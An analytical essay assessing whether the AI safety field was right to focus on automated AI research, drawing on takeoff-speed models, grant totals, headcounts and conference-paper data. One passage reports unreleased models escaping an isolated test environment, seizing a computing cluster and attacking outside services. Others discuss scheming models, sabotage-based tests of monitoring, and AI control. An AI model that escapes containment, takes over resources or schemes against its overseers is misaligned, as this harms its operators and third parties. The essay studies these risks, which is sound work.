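# Was it sound to concentrate AI safety effort on automated AI research?

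## The decision and the charge against it

Automated AI research, often called AI R&D automation, is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. That work includes writing the code that trains a model, running experiments, and deciding which experiments are worth the computing time. In a loose sense, it has already begun. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported in January 2026 that the leading AI companies were using their own models to speed up their research, often before releasing those models to the public. The companies want to go much further. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on how to track the change.

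From about 2024, a large part of the AI safety field (the researchers, funders and policy specialists who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI) centred its plans on automated AI research, because it could create a feedback loop. If AI systems can improve AI systems, the improved ones can do more research, and progress may keep accelerating, which is called an intelligence explosion. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Critics reply that this focus has drawn people and money away from dangers that don't require an intelligence explosion, such as deliberate attacks with existing AI or slow damage to economies and institutions.

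### Speed and date

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts many years. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level. A person's timeline doesn't determine how fast a takeoff they expect. Someone can expect an AI as good as the best researchers in 2027 and decades of ordinary progress after it, or expect that AI in 2045 and an unrecognisable world by 2046.

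The literature often fails to separate timelines from takeoff speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *What's the short timeline plan?* in January 2025. By "short timelines" he meant the following sequence: an AI able to replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, somewhere between ten thousand and a million automated researchers in 2028, and billions of superhuman AIs throughout society by 2030. The 2027 entry gives a date for automated research, while the later entries forecast a fast takeoff. Hobbhahn mentions the counterargument that hardware limits might slow self-improvement, but this affects the speed of takeoff and not the 2027 date.

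Inconsistent use of the term "slow takeoff" has added to the confusion. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a 2024 forum post, the author admits having long taken it to mean that takeoff would come later. Some specialists use it for smooth progress without sudden jumps, which may well finish sooner because AI contributes to the research throughout. A commenter added that one person may use "slow" for more than ten years and another for more than six months. The length of a takeoff also depends on where measurement starts. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures from the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could automate 100 per cent. Measuring only from when AI matches human researchers will probably give a shorter takeoff for the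 same events.

The distinction between when powerful AI arrives and how fast it then improves affects how to divide a safety budget. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who set out Google DeepMind's thinking in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, treat date and speed as separate assumptions with separate consequences. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, which would leave little time to prepare, so they favour safety measures that fit current training methods and that a company could put in place at short notice. They also find it plausible that automated research will set off runaway acceleration, leaving people very little time to notice and correct problems. For that case, they consider giving AI systems more of the safety work. Speed also affects who does the work. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, a post from 2022, points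 out that in a slow takeoff many alignment problems (failures to make AI do what its developers intend) show up early, in systems too weak to threaten anyone's survival. In a fast takeoff these problems don't show up early, and people already worried about catastrophe have to do most of the research.

The date of automation and the speed of takeoff are probably correlated, though authors disagree about the direction. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that later automation goes with slower takeoff, because companies will probably automate software improvement, the fastest feedback loop, before chip design and chip production, and because if each step of progress is hard, AI will both arrive late and improve slowly afterwards. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues instead that slow takeoff is more likely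 if AI comes soon, because only a handful of companies lead the field today and they can still coordinate. The first argument is about technical limits on speed and the second is about political ones, so both could be partly right. Under either argument, a forecast of the date can't replace a forecast of the speed.

### Three kinds of work under one label

Critics tend to target work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a whole. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, groups together company bosses' predictions, philosophers' writing on the intelligence explosion, and grants for technical alignment research. But the people who took automated research seriously were doing at least three different kinds of work,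 and the criticism applies much more to some kinds than to others.

One job is to keep the research systems themselves safe and under oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by removing human researchers from the process, or narrow it if AI tools make reviewers more effective. One proposed test is to have an AI system sabotage experiments and see whether the company's everyday monitoring catches it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that this tests the monitoring but reveals little about the staff. It adds that no existing proposal requires evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building before development continues.

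The charge is weak against this kind of work, because the work is useful at any speed of takeoff. IFP describes an episode in July 2026 in which instances of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. No intelligence explosion was under way. Prominent sceptics of a fast takeoff also want the oversight. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) lists preventing unmonitored self-improvement among the points on which people who expect a fast takeoff and people who doubt one could agree.

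The critics have a stronger case against preparing to have AI systems do safety research. In Hobbhahn's default scenario, a company uses the first model that can replace its top researchers to do a hundred years of safety research in less than one. This works only if the model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate). But anyone who expects a slow takeoff can leave much of the preparation to later researchers, who will have better models to practise on, and meanwhile pay people to work on the safety problems directly. The skills do carry over to some extent, since a method for getting trustworthy work out of an AI system should also help someone who wants it to find holes in hospital software.

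Researchers also work on forecasting an intelligence explosion and planning for it. They consider how long it would last, who would control the resulting systems, and what a government should do in the few months available. The charge is strongest against the planning, which is of little use if no explosion comes. Forecasting is easier to defend. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known statement of the sceptical view. It calls for policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as a first-rate goal, and the speed of takeoff is about as large an uncertainty as there is. It is less clear whether money can reduce it. Experts at a CSET workshop in July 2025 could not agree on whether AI progress would accelerate or plateau. The workshop's report warned that new data might not settle the matter, because the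 camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### The plan of 2024

In *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, the safety researcher Lawrence Chan described the plan for victory as he had understood it in mid-2024. The first step was to buy time, mainly through voluntary promises by AI companies to halt or add safeguards when tests showed dangerous capabilities. A less popular way to buy time was for one company to get so far ahead that it could spend many months of its lead on safety. Next, companies would build AI that could double or triple research productivity but was not too powerful to manage, and get useful work out of it. Finally, people would turn that work into technical and policy solutions. They had given this last step the least thought, and many hoped to "wing it", in Chan's words.

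The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but that there might be the political will for conditional commitments. It also assumed that human researchers had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment unaided. Its supporters expected relatively weak AI to do a lot of useful work under makeshift controls that would not have to work on stronger systems, and they thought people could state the technical problems clearly enough to hand them over. Because of these beliefs, some people went to work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and some tested models for dangerous capabilities. Others worked on controls for existing systems, or mapped out research programmes too large for human teams in the hope that AI would one day complete them.

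The plan fits poorly with the very fastest takeoffs. It depends on a period when AI is strong enough to help but weak enough to control, and a faster takeoff shortens that period. The plan Chan describes was in effect a bet that takeoff would be too fast for humans to do the work alone but slow enough for AI labour to help in time.

It is also unclear how many people had made the bet. One reader commented that this was "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley where many safety researchers have desks, and not the plan of the whole field. The same reader pointed out that Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, had spent much of its effort making sure other plans could also go ahead. Testimony from the time gives some support to Chan's account of Constellation. In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*, from July 2024, anonymous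 practitioners described growing interest in securing models against theft, supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and making structured arguments that a powerful system is safe. This is good evidence about one influential centre but very little evidence about the rest of the field. Chan was also writing quickly and from memory.

At the start of 2025, Hobbhahn asked what a company should do if it expected AGI by 2027 and would accept no more than three months' delay. He told planners to assume no scientific breakthroughs in safety and no major change in governance. At a minimum, he thought, companies had to secure their models against theft and make sure that the first AI to speed up alignment research was not scheming. One reader replied that a plan that assumes governments will not act in time leaves out the work that might get them to act well. Weeks later, in *The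 Game Board has been Flipped*, Lintz (2025) argued that shorter timelines, a new US administration and cheap, capable Chinese models had made many governance strategies obsolete, and that people should heavily discount any plan needing several years. Lintz reasoned that even a 30 per cent chance of AGI within four years could justify making that scenario a top priority, because it comes first and because preparing for it often sacrifices little if AGI comes later.

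Both posts base their argument mainly on when AI will arrive. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* accepts that AI may come soon but rejects the inference. It argues that a half-finished research programme gives future AI researchers something to take up, and that without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement of what to study. The philosopher Toby Ord worries, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, that the field is betting too heavily on early arrival.

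### The charge as a claim about allocation

The charge refers to two kinds of risk. Misuse risk is harm from people who deliberately use AI for attacks, for example on computer systems or with pathogens. Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes economies, institutions and the balance of power, with no single attacker or rogue system behind it. Shah and colleagues count harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) calls one such future a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a decisive event. Its author guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will be in this way.

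AlgorithmWatch's version of the charge is partly philosophical. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying a small probability of extinction by a vast number of future lives, so that the result always outweighs any present harm. They also suspect that this reasoning favours dangers whose causal chains are short and easy to model. Human rights violations, for example, could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy could fail to coordinate against a later catastrophe. Loi and colleagues consider that path about as plausible as misaligned AI and say it gets far less attention. They grant that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

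A stronger version of the charge doesn't need the philosophical argument. The critic can accept that a fast takeoff is possible and would be terrible. Skilled people, money and politicians' patience are scarce, and each added unit of effort on a problem tends to achieve less than the one before. By 2025, the critic says, work on automated research had taken up so much of these resources that the next researcher or million dollars would have done more good on misuse or structural risk. Much of the spending was also useful only if takeoff was fast, which nobody could know. On this view, even someone who thought a fast takeoff fairly likely should have spread the effort more widely.

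Put like that, the charge can be checked, and it could fail in more than one way. Figures on spending and staff may show less concentration than the critics suppose. Even if effort is concentrated, it may not have crowded out work on other risks, meaning that it may not have reduced the people, money or attention they would otherwise have received. For example, a donor who gave out of fear of an intelligence explosion might otherwise have given nothing to AI safety. Lintz denies crowding out when he says that preparing for early AGI sacrifices little elsewhere, but he gives no figures. Forethought gives a reason to doubt him, which is that people cannot always postpone the work that matters if AI progress is slower without losing something.

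Effort on automated research is also hard to separate from effort on other risks. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope because, they say, these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply. That exclusion looks like an example of the neglect critics describe, but misuse is one of the two risks their paper concentrates on. IFP's programme for managing automated research includes money for cybersecurity and for defence against biological threats, so a critic who counted the whole programme as spending on the intelligence explosion would include some of the work that critics are asking for.

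### Sound decisions and good outcomes

An allocation of effort was sound if the evidence available at the time justified it, and whether it turned out well is a separate question. If no hail falls one year, a farmer who bought hail insurance still decided well, and a neighbour who went without it was lucky. The decision to concentrate AI safety effort on automated AI research should be judged on both counts.

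Chan's reasons for pessimism in April 2026 are mostly about outcomes: company commitments had weakened, the more ambitious technical research had mostly not succeeded, and the US administration was openly hostile to AI safety. These outcomes count against the decision to adopt the 2024 plan only to the extent that people could have foreseen them. A hostile administration was a real possibility in mid-2024, with an election months away, and a careful planner would have allowed for it. The incidents of July 2026 strengthen the case for overseeing research systems now, but nobody who moved into that work in 2024 could have known about them.

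## How concentrated the effort was, and whether other work lost by it

Figures on how a field divides its resources cannot show on their own that one kind of work crowded out another, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose donors give $100 million to AI risks in one year, with $80 million for work on automated research and $20 million for everything else. Two years later they give $300 million, divided 270 to 30. The share for everything else has fallen from 20% to 10%, although the amount has risen by $10 million. If the donors would have given $300 million anyway and divided it as before, the other work would have received $60 million, so it has lost $30 million. But if they gave more than $100 million only because they were worried about automated research, the other work has gained $10 million.

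When one field's share of resources rises, another field loses if the total is fixed. It can also lose when the total is growing if both fields need the same scarce people, because it may be unable to hire even with plenty of money.

### Money

Most philanthropic money for AI safety has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports totals for AI safety and for biosecurity, the part of its giving closest to misuse risk. "Field-building" in the table means recruiting and training people for the field.

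| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 to 1 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected, full year) | over $150 million (year to date) | 6.7 to 1 |

The last ratio compares a full year of AI safety funding with part of a year of biosecurity grants. If the biosecurity figure covers eight months and grants continue at the same pace, they will reach about $225 million and the ratio will be about 4.4 to 1. The ratio was almost the same in 2024 and 2025, and whether it rises or falls in 2026 depends on how many biosecurity grants come late in the year. AI safety received far more than biosecurity throughout, but biosecurity funding more than doubled in 2025 and had more than doubled again well before the end of 2026.

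A critic can answer that other work might have grown even faster without this concentration. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to favour its most important bets, so projects do compete for its money to some degree. But it is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare this year, and it describes staff time as the main limit on its work. There is no sign of the cuts it would have to make if it were moving a fixed budget from one cause to another.

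Neither column matches the categories in the charge. Biosecurity grants also pay for defences against natural pandemics, and the AI column combines alignment, security and general recruitment. The AI column also seems to leave out policy grants, where much of the work on structural risk would appear. Coefficient Giving does not publish a figure for automated AI research.

Three of Coefficient Giving's recent grants do come close to the three kinds of work that go under that name. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that plans to automate much of its alignment research. Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control (getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its operators), is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is getting $68 million over three years. The three grants total about $300 million,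 equal to nearly a third of the billion dollars expected for 2026. But this is only a rough guide to the share spent on automated research. Someone who expected a slow takeoff could approve all three grants, and Epoch will spend part of its money on the economics of AI. On the other hand, some of the smaller grants that Coefficient Giving doesn't describe probably also fund work on automated research.

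The grantmaker's explicit bet on early AI is a team it set up in 2025 to work out what to do if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams are organised by theme and allow for a range of arrival dates. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of the AI work is worth doing even if the technology takes much longer. A team can also plan for early arrival without betting on a fast takeoff.

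Other funders are growing too. In a rough tally of public figures for AI safety funding in 2026, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directs about $350 million. The tally also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, $100 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures, and about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn finances. With Coefficient Giving and the smaller funds, the total is about $1.8 billion, up from roughly $550 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three quarters to a little over half.

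These figures are guesses, some of them crude. Longview's is twice its total for the first half of the year, and the tally includes some money twice because funders give through one another. But a small amount of double counting can't explain a threefold rise in one year, and it isn't useful to treat a total that grows this fast as fixed.

Much of the new money is also for the risks that critics call neglected. Macroscopic lists preventing AI misuse among its main aims. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (June 2026), the OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba described more than $130 million in grants that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising. The grants cover defence against engineered pandemics, protection of critical computer systems, AI model safety, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment,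 and that the foundation now regards this as only one part of the problem. He doesn't say how the money is divided among the four areas, so the share for preventing misuse could be anywhere from modest to most of the total.

In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* separately committed $1 billion to subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, along with training and technical support, for people who protect essential services. Much of that is a discount on OpenAI's own products, which is probably worth less to a hospital than the same amount in cash. It is still a large effort against misuse, and it began when concern about automated research was at its height.

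However, all this growth came late. A foundation that started giving in 2026 did not help a biosecurity group that could not get a grant in 2024. For 2024 and 2025, the main evidence against crowding out is that Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants kept pace with its AI grants.

### People

A count from September 2025 put about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author counted 300 and 100 for 2022. On these figures, non-technical work grew fivefold while technical work doubled, which makes it hard to argue that technical alignment was holding back other work. But the later count includes organisations that the earlier one missed, so some of the apparent growth comes from better searching.

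The author used web searches and an AI research tool to list 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, then looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and made an intuitive estimate for each. Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. Apart Research was listed twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was listed with 25 staff, though someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, put its technical staff at about 18, rather than the 10 listed, and added that many academics work on safety without belonging to any organisation that uses the word. Another reader noticed that the author kept revising past totals upwards, and estimated from the size of the revisions that the true figure might be 50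 to 100 per cent higher.

The count also puts each technical organisation in a single category, so all 40 people it assigns to Anthropic are listed under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, whatever their work. Only 11 people are listed under AI control. The count therefore can't be used to work out how many people were working on automated research.

Arb Research's review of technical safety in 2025, which Coefficient Giving paid for, divides the work more finely. One category is research into making AI solve the problem, which includes AI systems that supervise stronger ones or explain how other models work. The staff estimates in this category add up to between 20 and 80 people, excluding one line of research that has no estimate. The review estimates that 5 to 50 people work on control, and 10 to 50 on testing whether models know how to make biological or chemical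 weapons.

These ranges are too wide to show which group is larger, but they suggest that few people specialised in getting AI to do safety work at the end of 2025, even within technical safety. By comparison, Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on the everyday adjustment of models' behaviour at AI companies. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They also left out most work on misuse, along with policy, security and resilience, so their figures can't show how the effort on automated research compares with the work on risks that critics want to see funded.

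Lawrence Chan, who described the plan of 2024, is concerned about the concentration of safety talent in one company. In *Have we already lost?*, Chan claims that Anthropic employed more "skill-weighted" safety talent than any other organisation in 2024, though less than half of the total, and that by 2026 it employed a clear majority. Chan doesn't think this is bad in itself, since a plan that relies on a careful company taking the lead needs good people at that company. But he fears that the company could be wrong about key questions, or could reason badly because of money or status, and lead most of the field into the same mistakes.

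Chan gives no numbers and doesn't explain how to weight people by skill. One commenter called the claim an exaggeration because there are many other safety organisations. Another thought it false for governance, policy and forecasting but plausible for technical work. The 2025 headcount gives Anthropic 40 of about 620 technical staff. If that were right, each of the 40 would have to count for more than fourteen people elsewhere for the company to hold a majority, which is not believable. But 40 is probably much too low, and at least one reader of the count said so at the time. A reasonable guess is that Anthropic has the largest single group of technical safety researchers and that Chan's majority is doubtful outside technical work.

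Even if Chan is right, these people may not work on automated research. A safety researcher at Anthropic might work on interpretability, or on safeguards that stop customers from misusing a model. Still, concentration in one employer could lead to concentration on one risk if the employer assigns work based on its view of the future.

### Papers

One project had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026 and sort them by subject. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026.

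Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by training models to behave as intended, with 457. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards, which mostly concern people trying to make a model misbehave, had 783 papers between them, about a third of the total. Scalable oversight, the supervision of systems on tasks too hard for their supervisors to check, had 164, and control had 9. Judged by these papers alone, academic AI safety researchers focused more on attackers than on automated research.

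The dataset is unreliable on that point, though, because much safety work never goes to a conference. Researchers in control and in forecasting often publish reports, blog posts and preprints, and AI companies keep some of their findings private. The small number for control may therefore reflect where its researchers publish more than how many there are. Biological risk, with only 3 papers, may also be undercounted, since people who work on pandemics have little reason to send their results to a machine-learning conference. The classifier also put ethics and fairness in a separate class from safety, so the 2,328 don't include papers on discrimination or social harm.

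The data on who wrote the papers are more useful for judging whether other work was crowded out. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one, or 16 per cent. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the organisations and funders whose priorities the critics are attacking. A funder's enthusiasm for automated research can hardly have drawn these researchers away from work on misuse, because the funder wasn't paying them, though it may have influenced what they thought worth studying.

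### Talent and attention

None of these sources has a category for automated AI research, so the share of effort it took is unknown. The grant totals make it unlikely that other work lost money, at least in biosecurity. They are much weaker evidence about whether other work lost people, and the case for that kind of loss is stronger.

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving advertised for staff in a post titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. According to the post, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and check projects for them. The post argues that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient Giving hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year. The organisation had already closed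 one open call for proposals to give its staff more time to find founders for new projects.

One commenter doubted the recruitment post, which had a reason to make its vacancies sound urgent. The commenter could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each, and pointed out that another fund hires temporary grantmakers who give away millions after a month or two of work. The post's author replied that such organisations may want a wider range of donors, may fall below Coefficient Giving's standard for the next dollar, or may be waiting in a queue. If good applicants are waiting because nobody has time to read their proposals, then staff time is the scarce resource, and whoever decides what staff look at first is allocating it.

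Resolution launched in June 2026, under the name Sequent, with people from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small research nonprofit. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders acknowledge that a shortage of experienced researchers is already one of the things holding back new organisations, and that they may make it worse by recruiting the same people. They also don't plan to take on researchers who need a lot of mentoring, which may reduce openings for beginners. If Arb Research's figures are roughly right, Resolution alone could employ about as many people as worked on making AI do alignment research at the end of 2025.

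The money makes this competition stronger. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant provides $108 million up front and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Resolution also promises pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, and Coefficient Giving is encouraging its other grantees to budget for higher salaries too. An organisation working on misuse that needs the same machine-learning engineers will have to match those salaries or do without. Growth in the total doesn't protect it unless its own funding grows as fast.

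How much other work lost depends on whether people can move between the fields. Resolution's first recruits already worked on alignment, so the immediate losers were other alignment teams. A mathematician who studies learning theory was never likely to design hospital air filters, but security engineers, policy staff, grantmakers and founders of organisations can move much more easily. For example, the head of Coefficient Giving's short-timelines team oversaw the biosecurity team until 2024, according to the staff profile *Claire Zabel*. One career is very limited evidence, but it shows that the two fields share some people at senior level.

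New people also come in from outside the field. Coefficient Giving recently gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Recruiting mathematicians doesn't take people away from biosecurity. Over several years, this kind of recruitment could let the supply of talent grow to meet demand, as funding has. But it can't add many experienced managers within a single year, and a field that expects automated research within a few years makes most of its decisions a year at a time.

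Attention might also run short. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that apocalyptic warnings make people forget the damage AI is already doing. They found that people who were shown such warnings remained aware of present dangers. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically take attention away from present ones.

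This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to the public, who can worry about two things at once. It is weaker evidence about governments. A minister with room for one AI bill, or an official with one afternoon for a briefing, has to choose between topics, so an hour on how to pause automated research is not available for the security of hospital networks. Advocates who asked politicians for help with an intelligence explosion took up some of that limited time. Neither grant totals nor surveys of the public show whether it would otherwise have gone to misuse, structural risk, or something unrelated to AI.

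## What the evidence said about takeoff, then and now

The case for putting so many people and so much money into automated research depends first on how likely a fast takeoff was. In 2024 and early 2025, people had to estimate that probability from models of how research works and from the history of software. Since then, AI companies and outside evaluators have also published measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

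### The feedback loop

Research improves AI software, which here means everything about an AI system except its chips: the design of the model, the training method, the data and the tools around the model. Better software lets a company run more copies of a model, or a more capable one, on the same chips. Once AI systems do the research, better software therefore means more research effort, which goes into improving the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more effort. Progress speeds up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and slows down if it doesn't.

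Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out this condition for a world in which AI can do every task in AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. They held chips fixed because sceptics often argue that an intelligence explosion would have to wait for better chips and new factories. That objection fails if software improvements alone can drive the explosion.

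Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. The table shows one case in which the number of papers needed triples with each doubling and another in which it grows by half.

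| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if the number triples | Time taken | Papers needed if it grows by half | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the last, doublings keep coming every two months. If each requires three times as many, the workforce can't keep up, and each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle. If each requires only one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, that means infinite progress in eight months, but software would reach physical limits first, and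 nobody knows how far away those are.

For real research, Eth and Davidson count not papers but all the work ever done in a field. They define *r* as the number of times software doubles when this total doubles once. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With *r* at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With *r* at 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even the slower case gives a roughly thirtyfold improvement in less than a year. Eth and Davidson thought the best AI systems might already be improving by a similar amount each year when they were writing, but this progress would start from AI that could already do the work of human researchers. A fizzle could therefore still include one very fast year, though later years would be much slower.

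### What the history of software shows

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. For computer vision, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling would take about 82 per cent as long as the last. At 0.8, it would take about 19 per cent longer. Progress in the best-studied field would therefore probably accelerate, but the range includes values at which it would slow down.

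Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these have little to do with modern language models. The reinforcement learning figure also measures efficiency in using data rather than computing power.

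The estimates have other weaknesses. For computer vision, Epoch measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field, which misses changes in how good the researchers were. It also measured the compute needed to train a system, while the feedback loop depends partly on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson argue that these figures are probably too low for AI as a whole, because they leave out improvements in what models can do and gains from better use of a trained model. After allowing for this, their best guess was between 1 and 4, which they then had to lower to correct for another problem.

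### Computing power for experiments

Researchers had more computing power each year during the period Epoch studied. They used it to test ideas, usually by training models and comparing the results. If those experiments produced most of the progress, then adding researchers without adding chips would achieve much less than the historical figures suggest.

Growing computing power may also have kept ideas easy to find. Each new generation of chips let researchers try untested methods that only work in larger systems. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to keep looking for ideas among methods that work in systems of the same size.

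Eth and Davidson think automated AI researchers could get around much of this. More efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop a failing run early. But small experiments may become less useful as the best systems grow, because a weak model can't show how a much stronger one will behave.

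After this correction, their best guess for *r* fell to between 0.5 and 2. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the first four take fifteen months. If *r* is 2, the model reaches infinity in less than four months. The corrections are about as large as the quantity they correct, and they are based more on judgement than on data.

The largest models also take months to train, and a company can't use an improved model for research until its training is finished. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75 per cent, they fit into eight months. On this argument, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Training time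 might still prevent an explosion if shortening the runs used up so much of the efficiency gain that *r* fell below 1, a possibility Eth and Davidson leave open.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* presents a fuller model that also needs estimates of how far software is from its limits and how much less efficient research becomes when many workers do it in parallel. Ten researchers usually get less done in a month than one researcher does in ten months, because some duplicate each other's work and some need results that the others haven't produced yet. Allowing for this brings both the accelerating and the slowing cases closer to steady growth.

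### The case against full automation

The models above assume that AI can do all of AI research. Many sceptics doubt that assumption more than they doubt the value of *r*. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of CSET's July 2025 workshop, describes several ways automation could proceed without an explosion. Some draw on work by Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

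One argument is based on Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI does half of the research work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research can go at most twice as fast. If AI does 90 per cent, research can go at most ten times as fast. That would be a huge change, but research can't speed up further unless AI takes over the remaining tenth. Writing code and running experiments might be easy to automate, while inventing a new research programme or operating a data centre might not be.

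As AI takes over some tasks, further progress may also come to need new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research could then go very fast with people still central to it. Neither argument contradicts Eth and Davidson's calculation. Even with *r* well above 1, there could be no explosion if AI research is never fully automated.

People who expect an explosion reply that the bottlenecks would not last, because faster research would soon produce an AI that can do the remaining tasks too. Coding gives this view some support, since AI now does programming work that looked out of reach a few years ago. But success at tasks with a clear right answer may not carry over to tasks where it is hard to say what a good answer is. Choosing which experiment to run for a month on a large computing cluster is one of those harder tasks, and it matters a lot to the pace of research.

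Workshop participants also disagreed about what would follow outside the companies. An AI excellent at AI research might still need a lot of data, or slow trial and error, before it could do useful work in medicine or manufacturing. That would give governments some time to respond. *AI as Normal Technology* goes further and argues that social change sets the pace of AI's effects, but that argument is more about the damage done by a slow takeoff than about whether a fast one is likely.

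### What a careful planner could have believed in early 2025

Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent. They gave the figure reluctantly, in a footnote, because they didn't want readers to fix on it. It assumes that AI has automated research completely, the number of chips stays the same, and people don't deliberately slow progress. Companies will probably keep adding chips, which makes an explosion more likely than the figure suggests, but they or governments might hold back, which makes it less likely.

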